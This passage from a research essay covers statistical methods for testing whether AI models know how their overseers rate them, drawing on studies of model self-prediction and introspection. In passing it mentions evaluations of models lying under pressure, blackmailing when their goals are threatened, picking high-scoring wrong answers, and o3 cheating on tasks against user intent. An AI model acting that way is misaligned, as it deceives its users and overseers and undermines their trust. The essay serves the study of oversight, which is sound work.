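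If there is only one measurement of the self-view, the data can't show how reliable it is. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend assuming a range of reliabilities and seeing where the conclusion changes. For a partial correlation the adjustment is short enough to do by hand:

$$\frac{\alpha\, r_{PO} - r_{PS}\,r_{SO}}{\sqrt{(\alpha - r_{PS}^2)(\alpha - r_{SO}^2)}}$$

The false insight of 0.18 falls to 0.14 if we assume a reliability of 0.9, to 0.09 at 0.8, to zero at 0.7 and to −0.16 at 0.6. A result that changes sign within a plausible range of reliabilities is weak evidence. The 0.58 from the table, however, is still 0.55 at an assumed reliability of 0.7.

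Whichever remedy a developer chooses, the write-up should report the reliability of all three ratings and how the developer estimated it. *How Well Do We Know How Others See Us?* (2026), a systematic review of 93 studies, found that researchers use varied methods to measure how accurately people know others' views, and recommended reporting those methods transparently.

### When the self-rating already contains the overseer's opinion

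Controlling for the self-rating can also remove too much, as it would for model F if F had learned its self-description from its overseers. A less extreme model of this kind might have agreement and assumed similarity both at 0.95. If it predicts its marks from its self-description, its accuracy is 0.90, which equals the product of the other two correlations, so the partial correlation is zero. Its predictions are still very accurate because of what it learned from its overseers.

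A model that learned nothing from its overseers could produce exactly the same three correlations if it and the overseers both judge its behaviour accurately and it assumes that they see what it sees. The two cases differ in what caused the self-rating, and correlations don't show that cause. *why controlling for a variable doesn't usually work*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that different causal stories can produce the same data, so an analyst has to assume which way the causes run before estimating how strong they are. The only way to tell the cases apart is to intervene, for example by changing what the overseer rewards and checking whether the model's predictions follow.

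Psychologists have had a version of this dispute about liking. Malloy (2022), in *ARRMA*, describes Eisenkraft and colleagues' account, in which one person's liking causes another's. If Ann's liking for Ben makes Ben like Ann, and Ben assumes that his feelings are returned, he will be right about Ann by projecting. Controlling for Ben's own feelings would remove the accuracy he gained this way. Malloy objects that the causes run both ways, and shows that assumed reciprocity, actual reciprocity and accuracy are mathematically related, so studying one while ignoring the others gives biased estimates. The correlations between $S$, $P$ and $O$ also constrain one another. If agreement is 0.5 and assumed similarity is 0.8, accuracy must lie between −0.12 and 0.92.

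As assumed similarity approaches 1, this range narrows until the test stops working. At an assumed similarity of 0.99 and an agreement of 0.5, accuracy must lie between 0.37 and 0.62, and a 0.01 change in accuracy moves the partial correlation by 0.08. If $S$ and $P$ are identical, the partial correlation is undefined (zero divided by zero). The regression is more misleading in this case because it still returns a number. It fits the predictions perfectly from the self-ratings and sets the slope on $O$ to exactly zero, which a careless reader would mistake for evidence that the model lacks insight.

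For a noise-free test, then, insight is roughly a lower bound on how much the model's predictions depend on knowledge of its overseer, and accuracy is roughly an upper bound. When the two are far apart, as with the model at 0.95, we can't tell from these statistics how much the predictions depend on that knowledge.

### Level and pattern

A correlation ignores the level of the ratings, so researchers who want to measure level usually use a difference score, the average gap between predicted and actual ratings. Tsankova and Tair (2021), in *Meta-Accuracy of Very First Impressions*, reviewed 20 studies of how well people know the first impressions they make, four of which used difference scores.

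A difference score combines several kinds of error. Suppose the staff rate a model 3, 3, 5 and 5 on four behaviours. Model G predicts 2, 2, 4 and 4, and model H predicts 4 for all four.

| | Ratings | Average gap from actual | Correlation with actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 3, 3, 5, 5 | | |
| G's prediction | 2, 2, 4, 4 | 1 | 1.00 |
| H's prediction | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 1 | Undefined |

G knows exactly which behaviours the staff like and is a point too gloomy throughout. H has the average right and shows no idea of the pattern. Their difference scores are identical. Squaring the gaps doesn't help, as the algebra shows:

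$$\overline{(P-O)^2} = (\bar P - \bar O)^2 + (s_P - s_O)^2 + 2 s_P s_O (1 - r_{PO})$$

Here $s_P$ and $s_O$ are the standard deviations. The first term is the error in level, the second the error in spread, and the third the error in pattern. G's error is entirely in the first term and H's is entirely in the second. A developer should report the error in level, $\bar P - \bar O$, separately from the correlation, because an error in level and a low correlation need different fixes.

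Another misleading test of insight is to correlate the gap the model expects between its self-rating and the overseer's rating ($P - S$) with the actual gap ($O - S$). Both gaps include $S$, so they tend to correlate whatever the model knows. The correlation is 0.5 for three unrelated sets of random numbers of equal spread, and 0.16 for the zero-insight row of the first table, where accuracy comes purely from projection.

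Profile similarity, the correlation between two sets of ratings across many statements, has a different weakness. People tend to resemble the average person, so a judge who knows what people are usually like will score well without knowing anything about the one in question. *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?*, a study of looks and first impressions, gives the example of a judge named Paige, who might have read Tyler correctly from his behaviour or just described a typical person. The typical description is also flattering. Elsaadawy, Carlson and Borkenau (2024) studied whether some people are more accurate than others about the unique impressions they make on those close to them. The average ratings in their two samples correlated at 0.90 and 0.95 with how socially desirable the traits were.

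Profile similarity also depends on whether each statement describes a trait or its opposite. In the four-row table about files, the self-ratings and the staff's marks correlated at 0. If "Keeps answers short" were replaced with "Writes at length" and everybody gave the mirror-image answer, that row would change from 4 and 2 to 2 and 4. The correlation would rise to 0.45, although nobody's opinion had changed. Subtracting each statement's average across many models removes most of this problem, because reversing a statement then only flips the sign of both adjusted ratings.

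### The truth and bias model

In 2011 Tessa West and David Kenny published the truth and bias model, which estimates level, insight and projection in one equation. For a model's predictions across statements $i$, it reads

$$P_i - \bar O = b_0 + b_O\,(O_i - \bar O) + b_S\,(S_i - \bar S) + e_i$$

This is the earlier regression with the variables re-centred. The overseer's average is subtracted from the predictions, so $b_0$ is the number of points by which the model overestimates its marks on average. The slope $b_O$ measures the pull of the overseer's actual view on the predictions, $b_S$ measures the pull of the model's self-view, and $e_i$ is the residual. West and Kenny call these two pulls the truth force and the bias force.

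Fitted to models D and E, the equation gives this:

| | Level error ($b_0$) | Pull of actual ratings ($b_O$) | Pull of self-ratings ($b_S$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model D | 1.67 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Model E | 0.33 | 0.83 | −0.35 |

The equation picks out D's copying and E's slight optimism. (E's negative pull from the self-ratings rests on one statement, the only one it didn't rate 6, and means nothing.)

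A model that relies heavily on its self-view is biased because it is using something other than the overseer's opinion, but its predictions can still be accurate if the self-view matches that opinion. Yuan and colleagues applied this approach to leaders and followers judging how the other felt about their working relationship, and found the judgments both inaccurate and biased. Earlier reviews had put the correlation between the two parties' own feelings at only 0.37, so assuming that the other person felt the same way was a poor guide there, though a similar assumption might be quite a good one for a well-trained assistant.

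The truth and bias model fails in the same two ways as the simpler test. Noise in $S$ inflates the truth force, and a self-view copied from the overseer deflates it.

### The social accuracy model

The social accuracy model deals with the average profile, which the truth and bias model ignores. Lee Cronbach had split accuracy into components in 1955, and Kenny and La Voie had separated the contributions of the person judging and the person judged in 1984. According to Tsankova and Tair, Jeremy Biesanz combined the two approaches in 2010. Adapted to predictions by several models, the equation is

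$$P_{mi} = b_{0m} + b_{1m}\,(O_{mi} - N_i) + b_{2m}\,N_i + e_{mi}$$

where $m$ is the model, $i$ is the statement, and $N_i$ is the average mark overseers give to all the models on that statement. The slope $b_{2m}$, normative accuracy, shows how far the model's predictions follow the marks AI models usually get. The slope $b_{1m}$, distinctive accuracy, shows how far they follow the ways in which this model's marks depart from the usual ones. Each model gets its own slopes, which the method estimates together, so that models with little data borrow some information from the rest.

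Lees and colleagues fitted an equation of this type to their confessions. In their first experiment, adding the average profile of motives to allow for generic knowledge cut the accuracy slope from 0.41 to 0.23, and the slope on the average profile was 0.83. They tested for insight with a separate equation that included the writer's own view but not the average profile, so their insight figures may still include some generic knowledge. A developer with enough models can avoid this by putting $S$ and $N$ in the same equation.

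*Examining individual differences in meta-perceptive accuracy using the Social Meta-Accuracy Model* (Hater, Elsaadawy and colleagues, 2023) splits the actual ratings further, into a person's general reputation and what one judge thinks that the others don't. In four samples of first meetings, some people were much better than others at knowing their reputation, largely because others saw them as they saw themselves. In the same way, AI models could easily rank highest for accuracy because overseers happen to share their self-view. Elsaadawy and colleagues applied the same approach to 292 American students rated by friends, family and partners, and to 208 German students in groups of four who knew each other. Among people this close, some were better than others at knowing what a specific person thought of them, and these people tended to predict different opinions from different people.

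These equations need data from many models or many people. A developer with only one model can't estimate $N$ from that model's ratings and has to estimate it from marks given to other models on the same statements.

### Statements, sessions or whole models

Every correlation so far has been calculated across statements about one model, so it shows whether the model knows which of its habits the overseer likes more than others. The average-profile problem is worst with this kind of correlation. Statements on related topics also overlap, so 200 of them may hold much less information than 200 separate facts.

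A developer could instead keep one statement and vary the session. For example, the staff could rate 300 sessions for care with files, and the model could read each transcript, rate itself and predict the staff's mark. A positive result would then mean that the model can tell which sessions would displease the staff. Because the statement never changes, the model can't rely on the direction of its wording or on a guessed profile across traits. But it can still guess that sessions ending in failure get low marks. Several sessions on one task also tend to be similar, so a developer who treats ten of them as ten independent observations will be overconfident. Multilevel models like those Lees and colleagues used can allow for this by letting the intercept and slopes vary between groups.

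Comparing whole models on one statement tests whether the models that overseers rate highly also expect high ratings, beyond what their self-ratings would predict. This is closest to the comparisons Kenny and DePaulo made between students. However, few models are available. With 25, as in Contreras's study, the margin of error on a partial correlation near zero is about ±0.4, too wide to detect insight of 0.19. Models from one developer also share much of their training, so there are fewer than 25 independent cases. Answering habits matter more here as well. A model that tends to pick the top of the scale will rate itself highly and predict high ratings, which will look like projection even though it has nothing to do with how the model sees itself.

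A result from comparing habits within one model may not hold when comparing different models. Every model could know which of its own habits annoy its overseers, even if the models that annoy them most are no more likely than the rest to expect low marks. A single correlation pooled across all statements and models mixes these two questions and can't answer either one.

### What the tests assume

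- The scales are comparable. A 4 from the model should mean what a 4 from the overseer means, or the level error is meaningless. Correlations survive a uniform shift or stretch, but they suffer if a model squeezes every answer into 4s and 5s.
- The ratings are independent. If overseers have read the model's description of itself before marking it, agreement goes up for the wrong reason. The model shouldn't see the marks before predicting them either.
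- The relations are linear. Suppose a model expects a harsh mark only where it rates itself very low, and overseers mark in the same lopsided way. A straight-line adjustment leaves some of the self-view behind, and the leftover passes for insight.
- The measures are reliable, the self-rating above all.
- The predicted verdict doesn't influence the self-rating. Asking for the two ratings in separate conversations stops the model from copying one answer into the other, but it can't undo training that had already shaped the self-description.

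## Knowledge of this model or of AI assistants in general

Model E correctly predicted that the staff would mark it down for long answers. It may have known something about itself, or only that people find AI assistants long-winded. Generic knowledge is about how AI assistants usually behave or how people usually judge them, while specific knowledge is about how one model differs from the usual. A waiter who expects complaints about slow service is using generic knowledge if his reason is that the night is busy, and specific knowledge if his reason is that he keeps forgetting the bread.

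Controlling for the self-rating doesn't separate knowledge of this model from knowledge of AI assistants in general, because a model can pass a test of insight using only the latter. Developers mostly want warning of faults that other models don't have, which knowledge of assistants in general can't provide.

### People use both kinds

Mosch and Borkenau studied 52 groups of four German students who already knew one another. The students rated themselves and the other three members of their group on 30 items covering the main personality traits, then filled in the same items as they thought each of the others would rate them. *Psychologically Adjusted Persons Are Less Aware of How They Are Perceived* (2016), the resulting paper, divides the influences on these predictions into projection, normative insight and distinctive insight. Normative insight means relying on how others see the typical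 person, and distinctive insight means relying on how others see what is unusual about oneself. For a language model, the split puts the self-rating and the average profile into one equation, with the same symbols as before:

$$P_i = b_0 + b_S S_i + b_N N_i + b_D\,(O_i - N_i) + e_i$$

The slope $b_S$ measures projection, $b_N$ generic knowledge and $b_D$ specific knowledge.

Each of the three influences contributed separately to the students' predictions. Students with higher self-esteem and fewer symptoms of personality disorder projected more and relied less on distinctive insight. The longer students had known someone, the more they projected by assuming that this person saw them as they saw themselves.

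A high $b_N$ could come from knowing the individual or only from knowing what is typical, as with Paige's reading of Tyler. Only departures from $N$ can therefore show knowledge of the individual.

### Asking models how often they misbehave

The largest test of specific knowledge in language models, by Blandfort and Pawar, concerns behaviour. They ran nine evaluations on nine models from six companies. The evaluations measure demographic bias, misuse of tools under pressure, accuracy on exam questions, giving in to a user who is wrong, choosing a wrong answer because it scores more points, breaking an airline's booking policy, handing customers over to a human, lying under pressure, and blackmail or similar acts when a model's goals are threatened. Three of the models ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which makes twelve entries.

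The researchers divided each evaluation into conditions and measured a rate for each condition. In the test of caving in, for example, each exam subject, such as law or physics, was a condition. They then obtained a predicted rate for each condition and correlated the predicted rates with the measured ones.

Noise in the measured rates limits how well any prediction can correlate with them. If a model caves in on 30% of all physics questions, a sample of 20 will typically miss that figure by about ten points. Suppose the true rates also differ by about ten points from subject to subject. Half of the variation in the measured rates is then sampling noise, so their reliability is 0.5, and even a perfect predictor would correlate with them at only $\sqrt{0.5}$, or 0.71. This maximum is called the noise ceiling. Blandfort and Pawar estimated it for each model on each evaluation by simulating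 repeated measurements, and dropped the cases where it fell below 0.71. They also dropped cases with no variation to predict, such as GPT-5.5 on the blackmail evaluation, where it did not misbehave in any of the 24 conditions.

To avoid fooling themselves, they also set aside part of each evaluation as a test set (23 of the 57 exam subjects, for instance). They used the rest to choose the best wording for each question, wrote down what they expected to find, and then scored the test set once. Of 13 expectations, nine held, one held in part and three failed. In one of the failures, models seemed to know themselves particularly well on exam accuracy and misuse of tools in the data used to choose the wording, but that advantage disappeared on the test set.

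| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's measured behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself from a description | +0.04 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general from a description | +0.16 |
| The model, shown its own rates on other conditions | +0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, shown those same rates | +0.28 |
| The model, asked about itself and shown the exact test questions | +0.24 |
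| The model, asked about AI agents in general and shown the exact test questions | +0.28 |
| Average of other models' answers about themselves, given the exact test questions | +0.35 |
| Average of other models' measured behaviour | +0.53 |

Information helped. A generic question that didn't mention the model did as well as the personal one. Its result was slightly higher (+0.28 versus +0.24), but the difference is within the margin of error.

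The two highest figures need more care. Averaging many models' answers cancels out individual errors, which gives the average an advantage over one model's answer. The +0.53 comes from measurements on the same conditions the models were asked about. No model had those measurements when it answered, and Blandfort and Pawar don't treat the figure as a standard that self-prediction must meet. In their fairest comparison, which doesn't average answers, they checked how well each model's answers about itself fitted its own behaviour and other models' behaviour. The fit was +0.27 for its own behaviour and +0.25 for other models' behaviour, a difference of +0.02.

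### How much there was to know

A model can't show specific knowledge where it behaves like every other model. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much there is to know from the correlation between a model's rates and the average rates of the others, $r_{\text{pool}}$, and the noise ceiling, $c$:

$$\text{specific share} = 1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

Dividing the correlation by the ceiling corrects for noise, squaring the result turns it into a share of variation, and subtracting that from 1 gives the share that the other models can't account for. This unexplained share was about 0.04 for exam accuracy, since models find the same subjects hard, and about 0.10 for choosing high-scoring wrong answers. The poor performance of self-reports on those two evaluations is therefore weak evidence about self-knowledge.

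Although the share was about 0.97 for breaking the airline's policy, models' descriptions of themselves correlated with their behaviour at only +0.01. Each model had only seven test conditions there, so I would give more weight to the result for demographic bias, where the share was 0.76 and there were 33 conditions. When shown the exact questions, models scored +0.26 both when asked about themselves and when asked about AI agents in general.

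After controlling for other models' behaviour, predictions from the exact questions still correlated with the model's own behaviour at +0.12, mostly because of demographic bias and caving in. This is at most weak evidence that models have specific knowledge of themselves, because the correlation could also come from anything the other models' average misses, such as a better reading of the questions. The most capable models predicted their own behaviour only +0.02 better than the smaller ones, but the margin of error was too wide to rule out a modest improvement.

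A second group, Kim and Moon (2026), has since found much the same with newer models. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* asked 33 models that can read images, including GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5, to predict their accuracy on tasks such as counting objects, judging distances and reading charts. For the models with downloadable weights, the average accuracy of other models correctly predicted which of two tasks a model would find harder 94% of the time. The model's own predictions were right 52% of the time, about the same as chance. A good overall estimate can conceal this. GPT-6.1 Terra predicted an average accuracy of 86% and achieved 87%, but the task it expected to do worst on was one of its best.

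After controlling for difficulty that all models share, Kim and Moon found a correlation of +0.12 between models' predicted and actual accuracy. When they substituted other models' predictions about themselves as a baseline, the correlation was −0.01. The difference suggests that models have a little knowledge specific to themselves, but its margin of error just reaches zero.

### The flattering first person

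Asking a model about itself rather than about AI agents in general does change its answers, mainly by making the rates it gives higher or lower overall. On the six evaluations where a high rate means harm, the gap between the two sets of rates was 0.15 when models had only a description of the evaluation and 0.09 when they had the exact questions. On exam accuracy, where a high rate reflects well on the model, the shift was in the opposite direction.

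Models often seem to answer "would you?" by stating a policy ("I would not"), and questions about AI assistants in general by estimating a frequency. In a follow-up experiment, Blandfort and Pawar changed only the subject of the question, from "you" to a typical AI agent, and the share of answers that were exactly zero fell from 72% to 49%.

Compared with what they actually did, models' estimates of their own rates were 0.19 too low on average across all the evaluations, and their estimates for AI assistants in general were only 0.07 too low. But for choosing high-scoring wrong answers, where the two estimates differed most, models were nearly right about themselves and their estimates for assistants in general were 0.31 too high. The error varies by behavior, so a developer can't correct a self-description by adding a fixed amount to it.

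### Training a model on its own record

If models lack specific knowledge, a developer might try to teach it by fine-tuning, which is further training on a small, chosen set of examples. Blandfort and Pawar tried this with four models. They measured each model's tendency to say yes by comparing how often it endorsed a behaviour when "yes" was the endorsing answer and when "no" was. Then they trained each model on its own rates of answering yes.

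Training made the models much better at predicting their own behaviour, but it also changed that behaviour. Llama-3.3-70B's tendency to say yes shifted by 0.27, so its self-predictions partly described the model before training. The shift was only 0.05 in Gemma-4-31B, so what that model had learned about itself remained nearly accurate.

This is a fixed-point problem. Write $B(M)$ for the behaviour of model $M$, and $F(M_0, B)$ for the model that results from fine-tuning the original model $M_0$ on a record of behaviour $B$. One round of training gives

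$$M_1 = F(M_0, B(M_0))$$

$M_1$ has learned to describe $B(M_0)$, but its own behaviour is now $B(M_1)$. A developer could measure the new behaviour, fine-tune the original model on that instead, and repeat. The process settles only if it reaches a model $M^* = F(M_0, B(M^*))$, whose training record matches its behaviour after training. Repeated rounds may never reach such a model. Blandfort and Pawar ran one round.

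The models' learning was also narrow. After training, Llama described its own demographic bias better, with the correlation up by 0.22. But training had also made Llama more typical, so the average of other models' behaviour predicted Llama's behaviour better too, by 0.13. Only the remaining 0.09 can count as self-knowledge, and there was no consistent gain on exam accuracy or caving in.

Kim and Moon's models learned how accurate they were overall but not which tasks were hard for them. A model trained on another model's record identified the harder tasks just as well as one trained on its own.

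### When a model predicted itself better than another could

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) had earlier reported more encouraging results. It tested GPT-4o, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B on simple questions about how they would answer a prompt. For example, a model might be asked what the second character of its reply to "What is the next country? Laos, Peru, Fiji" would be. If it would have answered "Togo", the correct response is "o".

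Without training, models predicted their own behaviour only slightly better than if they had always guessed the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned one model, M1, on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and a second model, M2, on the same number of examples of M1's behaviour. If those examples contain everything there is to learn about M1, M2 should predict M1 as well as M1 predicts itself. On kinds of task that neither model had trained on, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. More data didn't close the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%. GPT-3.5 had only a tiny advantage in predicting itself.

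Binder and colleagues noticed that fine-tuning shifts behaviour, so they trained M2 on what M1 did after M1's own training. In another experiment, they changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no new examples of self-prediction. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so it was not just repeating what it had memorised.

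The advantage disappeared on harder tasks. Models couldn't predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, and the training didn't consistently help on other tests of self-knowledge.

Others dispute what the result means. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a rival explanation, that a model predicts itself well because it predicts any similar model well, and no model is more similar to it than itself. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) tested this on 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random starting point of their training. A model that introspects should predict itself better than it predicts a nearly identical model, but the paper found no such advantage.

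*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) is newer evidence for Binder's side. It measured how much a model's explanations of its behaviour help a separate model predict that behaviour. Models' own explanations helped more than explanations other models wrote about them, even when the other models were stronger. Models that reason step by step may get some of this advantage from seeing their own reasoning, but Gemma 3, the only non-reasoning family in the study, showed the advantage too.

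### Why both results can hold

Binder and colleagues asked about a model's next answer to one prompt, while Blandfort and Pawar asked how often a model does something over many prompts. A model can in principle answer the first kind of question by working out its answer to the prompt and reporting a feature of it. For the second kind, it would have to do this over a range of prompts and average the results.

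Blandfort and Pawar tested this directly by repeating Binder's kind of training. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy about its next answer rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its self-reports and its measured behaviour only rose from +0.18 to +0.19. Three other models showed the same pattern. They hypothesise that fine-tuning can connect a model's words to something it already computes, but that the model doesn't compute how often it does something across many situations, so training can only add that rate as a memorised fact. They haven't looked inside the models to check.

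In their last experiment, Kim and Moon had each model answer five questions of the same type without telling it whether it was right, then averaged the probability it gave to its own answers. After the same adjustment for shared difficulty, this average correlated with the model's accuracy at +0.26, about twice the correlation for the predictions the model had stated beforehand. Most of these models had information about their own weaknesses, but it became available only when they started answering.

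### From behaviour to verdicts

These studies all asked models to predict what they would do or whether they would get an answer right, not to predict a verdict. Blandfort and Pawar sorted their nine evaluations by how much the outcome depends on a judgment about the response. In four, it depends only on what the model does, such as making a forbidden booking change. Exam accuracy depends fully on an answer key, which they note a model could not learn through introspection.

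An overseer's opinion is even further removed from the model's own computation, so these results can't show how well models predict overseers' verdicts. Models might predict verdicts better, because people publicly discuss what they like in an assistant more than they discuss one model's failure rate on law questions. But that would be knowledge of assistants in general, so the same controls apply.

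The developer puts the same statement to the model in two separate conversations, asking in one how the staff would rate this model and in the other how the same staff would rate a typical AI assistant. Nothing else should change. When Blandfort and Pawar also rewrote the description of the situation in the third person, the correlation for the question about a typical assistant fell from +0.19 to +0.06, so a careless rewrite could make a model appear to have knowledge specific to itself.

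Two more invented models, J and K, get the same marks from the staff. They also predict the same marks for a typical assistant, and these predictions exactly match the marks other models receive.

| Statement | Predicted for a typical assistant (J and K) | J's prediction for itself | K's prediction for itself | Actual rating (J and K) | Other models' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes care with users' files | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
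| Keeps answers short | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Admits mistakes | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Tests code before handing it over | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Says when it is unsure | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

J's accuracy (.87) is close to K's (.96), but J predicts the same ratings for itself as for every other model, while K correctly predicts that it is worse than usual with files and better than usual at testing code. The developer can measure this kind of self-knowledge by subtracting the typical column from each model's predictions, subtracting the other models' average from the actual ratings, and correlating the two sets of differences. The result is .85 for K and undefined for J, whose predicted differences are all zero. Because the two sets of differences have no rating in common, this method avoids the false correlation that comes from subtracting the self-rating from both sides.

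Blandfort and Pawar ran the behavioural version of this test in four forms. The results were between −0.03 and +0.05, and none was distinguishable from zero.

J knows what the staff think of AI assistants in general. This may include tastes peculiar to these staff, since the question about J and the question about assistants both concern the same people's judgments. J doesn't know how the staff think it differs from other assistants.

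**Other models' predictions can serve as a baseline.** The developer asks several other models how the same staff would rate *them*, then checks how well those predictions match this model's marks. If they match as well as this model's own predictions do, its accuracy is no evidence of knowledge specific to itself. The comparison should include both the average prediction and the individual ones, because averaging has the advantage of cancelling errors. It should also include close relatives, such as the previous version of the same model, given the argument that similar models predict each other well. A stricter version, after Binder and colleagues, would train a second model on this model's past marks and see which of the two predicts its new marks better. Training this model on its own marks runs into the fixed-point problem with an extra step, because the training changes its behaviour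 and the new behaviour earns new marks.

The same formula gives the specific share of the verdicts, with marks in place of rates, so $r_{\text{pool}}$ becomes the correlation between this model's marks and the average marks of other models on the same statements. If that correlation is 0.7 and the noise ceiling is 0.9, the specific share is $1 - (0.7/0.9)^2$, or about 0.40. A model that knew perfectly how assistants are usually marked, and nothing about itself, could then reach an accuracy of 0.7. If the share were 0.04, as it is for exam accuracy, such a model would come within 2% of the ceiling, and the developer would need different statements to test for specific knowledge. A small or noisy set of other models lowers $r_{\text{pool}}$ and makes the share look larger than it is.

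The average profile has to come from overseers' ratings. Lees and colleagues built theirs from the motives their writers reported for themselves. This worked for confessions, but models' self-ratings may not resemble overseers' ratings of them.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, shows how to get at the same share by splitting the variation in scores into parts. Anand collected 350,000 scores from LLM judges. Some of the variation arises because certain models do better overall ($\sigma_s^2$), some because certain questions draw lower marks from everyone ($\sigma_i^2$), and some because a particular model does unusually well or badly on a particular question ($\sigma_{si}^2$). The rest comes from the judges and from chance. A correlation across statements ignores a model's overall level, so for one model the specific share is

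$$\frac{\sigma_{si}^2}{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_{si}^2}$$

With many other models in the comparison, this equals Blandfort and Pawar's formula.

Anand focuses on $\sigma_s^2$, which matters for comparing whole models. It accounted for 4.1% to 4.5% of the variation on two widely used benchmarks and 19.2% on a third. Where the share is as small as on the first two, a model that predicts the typical score for itself will rarely be far off, whatever it knows.

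Anand also found that stored replies can inflate an estimated noise ceiling. To measure chance variation, the study had each judge score the same answer three times. At first, 99.8% of the repeats were identical because the service delivering the judges' scores was returning stored copies of the first reply. Those copies would have made the judges seem almost perfectly consistent.

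## Knowing one's behaviour and knowing the overseer's standard

Model K correctly predicted that the staff would give it a 5 for care with files, a point below what other assistants get. To work that out, K would need a belief about its own behaviour (how often it deletes files people wanted to keep) and one about the overseer's standard (how many marks the staff take off when it does). A model can be right about one and wrong about the other.

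Call the model's actual behaviour $B$ and the overseer's standard $g$, so that the actual rating is $O = g(B)$. The model has only its own versions of these, $\hat B$ and $\hat g$, and its predicted rating is

$$P = \hat g(\hat B)$$

### Four ways to arrive at a mark

Suppose the staff start each model's score at 7 and take off 2 points for every 10% of its sessions in which it deletes a file without asking. Four invented models all do this in 20% of their sessions, so the staff give each of them a 3.

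| What the model is right about | Rate it believes | Deduction it expects per 10% | Predicted rating | Actual rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour and standard | 20% | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Behaviour only | 20% | 0.5 | 6 | 3 |
| Standard only | 5% | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Neither | 40% | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose a model often deletes files without asking. If it is right only about its behaviour, it thinks the staff would rather have a tidy disk than be asked each time, and it will probably admit the habit freely because it sees nothing to hide. If it is right only about the standard, it knows how much the staff mind but sincerely reports that it hardly ever does it. If it is wrong about both, it might think itself twice as bad as it is and the staff half as strict, so that its errors cancel and it correctly predicts their judgement.

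A developer who looked only at the predicted ratings would pass the model that is right by luck. They also couldn't distinguish the two models that expect a 6, although one needs to be told what the staff want and the other needs to see its own record. The insight statistics can't make these distinctions either, because they are calculated from the final prediction.

METR's tests of o3 contain real examples of two of these rows. When o3 admitted that its cheating went against the user's intention, it was right about both its behaviour and the standard. On other tasks, it thought its cheating was what the user wanted, so it was wrong about the standard.

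Errors in the two beliefs don't simply add up. Take a model that puts its rate at 5% and the deduction at 1 mark, and so expects 6.5 when it will get 3. If the developer tells it its true rate, it expects 5. If the developer tells it the true deduction instead, it expects 6. Only both facts together bring it down to 3. The error splits like this:

$$P - O = \big[\hat g(\hat B) - \hat g(B)\big] + \big[\hat g(B) - g(B)\big]$$

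The left bracket is the error about behaviour, here 1.5, and the right bracket is the error about the standard, here 2. This split depends on which belief is corrected first. Correcting the standard first gives 0.5 for the standard and 3 for behaviour, so a developer shouldn't report that a fixed percentage of the error comes from either belief.

Real staff don't deduct marks by formula. They read some transcripts and skim others, and one wiped photo album may lower a model's mark more than ten stray log files. The formula still shows which facts a developer has to collect.

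### Testing each belief separately

A developer can find out what a model believes it does by asking a neutral question, such as "In 100 sessions where you clear disk space, in how many would you delete a file without asking first?" The developer can then compare the answer with a count of how often the model actually does this. "How often are you careless with files?" would be a worse question because the answer depends on what the model thinks counts as careless, which is partly a belief about the standard.

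Neutral wording doesn't fully remove flattery from self-reports. Blandfort and Pawar found that models tend to answer "would you?" with a policy instead of a frequency, and they can do that however blandly the developer describes the act. Including some behaviours that nobody minds, such as using a loop in code, therefore helps. If the model's errors are just as large on these, flattery isn't the main cause.

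To find out what standard a model attributes to the staff, the developer gives it a transcript, says that another model produced it, and asks how the staff would mark it. The behaviour is already on the page, so the model's opinion of its own habits shouldn't affect the answer. Staff then mark the same transcript without knowing which model wrote it. The best transcripts for this are the model's own, because they contain the behaviour that the staff will actually be judging. The developer can also run each one a second time, labelled correctly, to see whether the model expects the staff to be kinder to it than to a stranger. (A model may recognise its own writing whatever the label says, so some transcripts should really come from other models.)

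With both measurements, the developer can check whether the model's predicted rating follows from its beliefs. The developer asks the model how the staff would mark an assistant that deletes without asking in 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% of sessions, then finds the mark for the rate the model reported for itself. For the model that is right only about the standard, that mark should be 6. If it predicts a 3 when asked directly for its own rating, the prediction came from something other than those beliefs, perhaps from having read many complaints about assistants that delete files.

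### Predicting behaviour in neutral words

In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) asked 18 models neutral questions about their own behaviour, such as whether a change to a prompt would alter their answer or how likely their code was to contain a particular feature. They then ran the models and compared the predictions with what the models did.

A raw score on such questions can make a model look better than it is. If a change to the prompt alters its answer only 5% of the time, it can score 95% by always saying "no". Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a simple rule that uses the model's overall habits but no information about the specific case, such as always giving the most common answer. They call the difference skill, so a skill of zero means the model did no better than the rule.

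Models showed limited skill at predicting their own behaviour, and more capable models weren't always better at it. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both correctly answered 623 to a sum. When the researchers inserted a short misleading statement, GPT-5.5 switched to 622 in nine out of ten trials and Gemini in all ten. Both had predicted that the insertion would not change their final answer. In another example, Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92% chance that its code would call one of a list of built-in functions, but only one of its five attempts did.

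Zeng and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate failure, and five attempts are too few to estimate a rate reliably. But calling a built-in function doesn't make a program look worse, so a bias towards favourable self-reports doesn't explain the error. These models had poor knowledge of $B$ even where no standard was involved.

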